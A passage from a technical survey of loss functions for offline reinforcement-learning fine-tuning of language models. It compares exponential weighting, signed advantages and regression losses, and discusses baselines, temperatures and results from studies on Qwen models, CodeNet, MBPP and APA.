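The two temperatures in A*-PO and OAPL avoid this. Computing the baseline at a high temperature keeps it close to the mean reward, and the sum of the targets is then well above 1. Sakhi and colleagues get a similar effect with one temperature by using the advantage

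A = r − mean + β

The average of A/β is then 1, so the sum of the targets is at least e (about 2.7), and τ is provably at least 1. Adding β is also equivalent to adding a little supervised training on every stored answer, which keeps the model near μ.

How cautious the resulting target is about the pass rate depends on β. On the hard prompt, its pass rate is 0.56 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.9996 for the tilted target. At β = 0.01 its pass rate is 0.9999, so the caution can only affect how the model divides probability among correct answers.

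### Tests with small β and stale data

In the Qwen3-8B tests described earlier, small values of β made training unstable with the log-mean-exp baseline but not with r − mean + β. Sakhi and colleagues also increased the lag, the number of updates between the model that wrote the responses and the model in training, from 32 to 128 and 256. With r − mean + β, accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems ended higher and entropy stayed reasonably steady at every lag. With the log-mean-exp baseline, entropy either collapsed or grew erratically, depending on the lag, and accuracy suffered.

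These results fit the theory well, but they don't show that the new advantage beats OAPL as people use it. The comparison used a single temperature for both the baseline and the log-ratio, whereas Ritter and colleagues used a separate one for each and trained stably with a lag of about 400. Each update also probably used few responses, because each of the four processors handled only one prompt, and this would make any method noisier.

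The three kinds of loss differ in several practical ways:

| | Exponential weights | Signed advantages | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on wrong answers | Model copies them at low weight | Pushes them down without limit unless damped | Pushes them down to a set ratio |
| Probabilities under μ | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Effect of a per-prompt baseline | Moves effort between prompts | Changes every step after the first | Changes the target |
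| Group with equal rewards | Model copies the answers | No update if mean-centred | Holds them at their old probability with log-mean-exp |

If the advantage is r − mean + β, the last entry changes slightly. Every answer in an all-wrong group then has an advantage of β, so its target is 2.7 times its old probability, which is a small change for a long response.

### Signed and exponential weights on code

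Wu and colleagues compared signed and exponential weights directly. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the Python solutions in CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to about 4,000 programming problems. Most of the solutions were correct, so they kept at most 50 correct ones per problem. They built groups of four solutions, each with at least one correct and one incorrect.

They tested three weights. The first two were signed: the reward minus the leave-one-out mean, and GRPO's advantage, which divides by the group's standard deviation. The third was the exponential of GRPO's advantage, with a temperature of 1. In a group with one correct program and three that fail in the same way, the exponential weights are 5.65 for the correct program and 0.56 for each of the others, so the three failures together have 23% of the weight.

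The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent, were:

| Training | Introductory, 1 attempt | Interview, 1 attempt | Competition, 1 attempt | Introductory, 10 attempts | Interview, 10 attempts | Competition, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 7.01 | 1.42 | 11.9 | 25.7 | 8.22 |
| Supervised | 9.21 | 11.30 | 1.38 | 16.5 | 30.3 | 6.29 |
| Signed, leave-one-out | 6.98 | 10.31 | 2.06 | 13.8 | 27.8 | 8.04 |
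| Signed, GRPO advantage | 7.72 | 12.14 | 2.67 | 14.7 | 30.2 | 11.54 |
| Exponential | 7.14 | 11.09 | 2.38 | 15.1 | 30.3 | 9.97 |

Exponential weights scored higher than supervised training on competition problems (2.38% vs. 1.38%) but lower on introductory ones (7.14% vs. 9.21%). With one attempt, the signed GRPO advantage scored slightly higher than exponential weights at every difficulty. With ten attempts, it scored higher only on competition problems.

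The 0.5-billion-parameter model gave a very different picture:

| Training | Introductory, 1 attempt | Interview, 1 attempt | Competition, 1 attempt | Introductory, 10 attempts | Interview, 10 attempts | Competition, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| Supervised | 1.94 | 1.87 | 0.16 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.87 |
| Signed, leave-one-out | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.35 |
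| Signed, GRPO advantage | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Exponential | 1.67 | 2.15 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 0.70 |

Here the signed losses barely helped, while exponential weights did about as well as supervised training. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models may need a different reward scale. A simpler explanation is that exponential weights, unlike signed losses, include some plain supervised training, as described earlier. A model that can hardly solve any of these problems may first need to copy working programs.

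MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, gave similar results. The small model solved 36.2% of them before training. The signed GRPO advantage raised this to 39.4%, while supervised training and exponential weights both lowered it to 35.0%. Copying human code seems to have slightly harmed the model when it already had some skill. The large model stayed between 63.2% and 64.4% with every method.

Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs and did not systematically tune the learning rate or batch size, so differences of a point or less could easily be noise. They limited training to one processor and less than 30 hours for the larger model. A short run also gives a signed loss less time to drive failures to extremely low probabilities.

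The data came from people, so a group's mean reward is a poor measure of how hard the problem is for the model. Every group of four had to include both correct and incorrect programs, which makes the means even less informative because they can only reflect one, two or three correct programs. This requirement removed problems with no correct solution and groups in which every program was correct, the two cases in which exponential weighting only trains the model to copy answers.

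### An early comparison

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared AWR with a squared-error loss three years before OAPL. The paper's method, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), fits the model's log-probability to the starting model's log-probability plus the advantage divided by the temperature. It uses a separate value network for the baseline and treats each token as a separate action.

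Most of the experiments were online, with rewards from a learned model. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, APA reached a higher reward than AWR and PPO while staying close to the starting model. With the two smaller models, PPO got worse during training, while AWR and APA remained stable. On StackExchange questions, AWR was somewhat unstable at every setting tested.

Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for APA but 1 for AWR, because AWR's loss exploded at 0.1. The higher temperature made AWR's weights much flatter, which could explain part of its lower reward. The explosion also shows that exponential weights can fail at a temperature where a squared loss works.

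The ranking changed offline, when Zhu and colleagues trained models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters on all the responses in the conversation dataset, scored by the reward model. AWR beat ILQL, an offline method that learns a value for each token, while APA's performance dropped. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between the stored responses and what the model itself writes. APA's squared loss directly constrains the probabilities of stored responses only. None of the offline methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning, so these results only weakly support AWR.

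### Evidence about the baseline

Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used only centred advantages in the exponential, so their experiments can't show whether centring is better than using raw rewards. Brantley and colleagues varied the baseline V in their regression loss by lowering the temperature used to compute it from infinity, where V is the mean reward, to 1/8. For a prompt like the hard one, this raises the baseline from 0.10 to about 0.71. Training reward and accuracy on MATH500 improved steadily as the temperature fell, so the mean reward was the worst baseline they tested. They warn that an even lower temperature would make V too optimistic.

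This can be reconciled with the results for Sakhi and colleagues' proposal, which at β = 0.001 is almost the same as subtracting the mean, if the best baseline for a regression loss lies above the mean but well below the best reward. Sakhi and colleagues compared their proposal with a baseline computed at 0.001, which is close to the best reward in the group, and Brantley and colleagues never tried a baseline that extreme. The training data also differed, since Brantley and colleagues used fresh responses in the second stage.

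Neither result applies to exponential weights, where a baseline does not change the targets. The better scores in Brantley and colleagues' experiment could come entirely from better targets within each prompt, with no change in the balance between easy and hard prompts.
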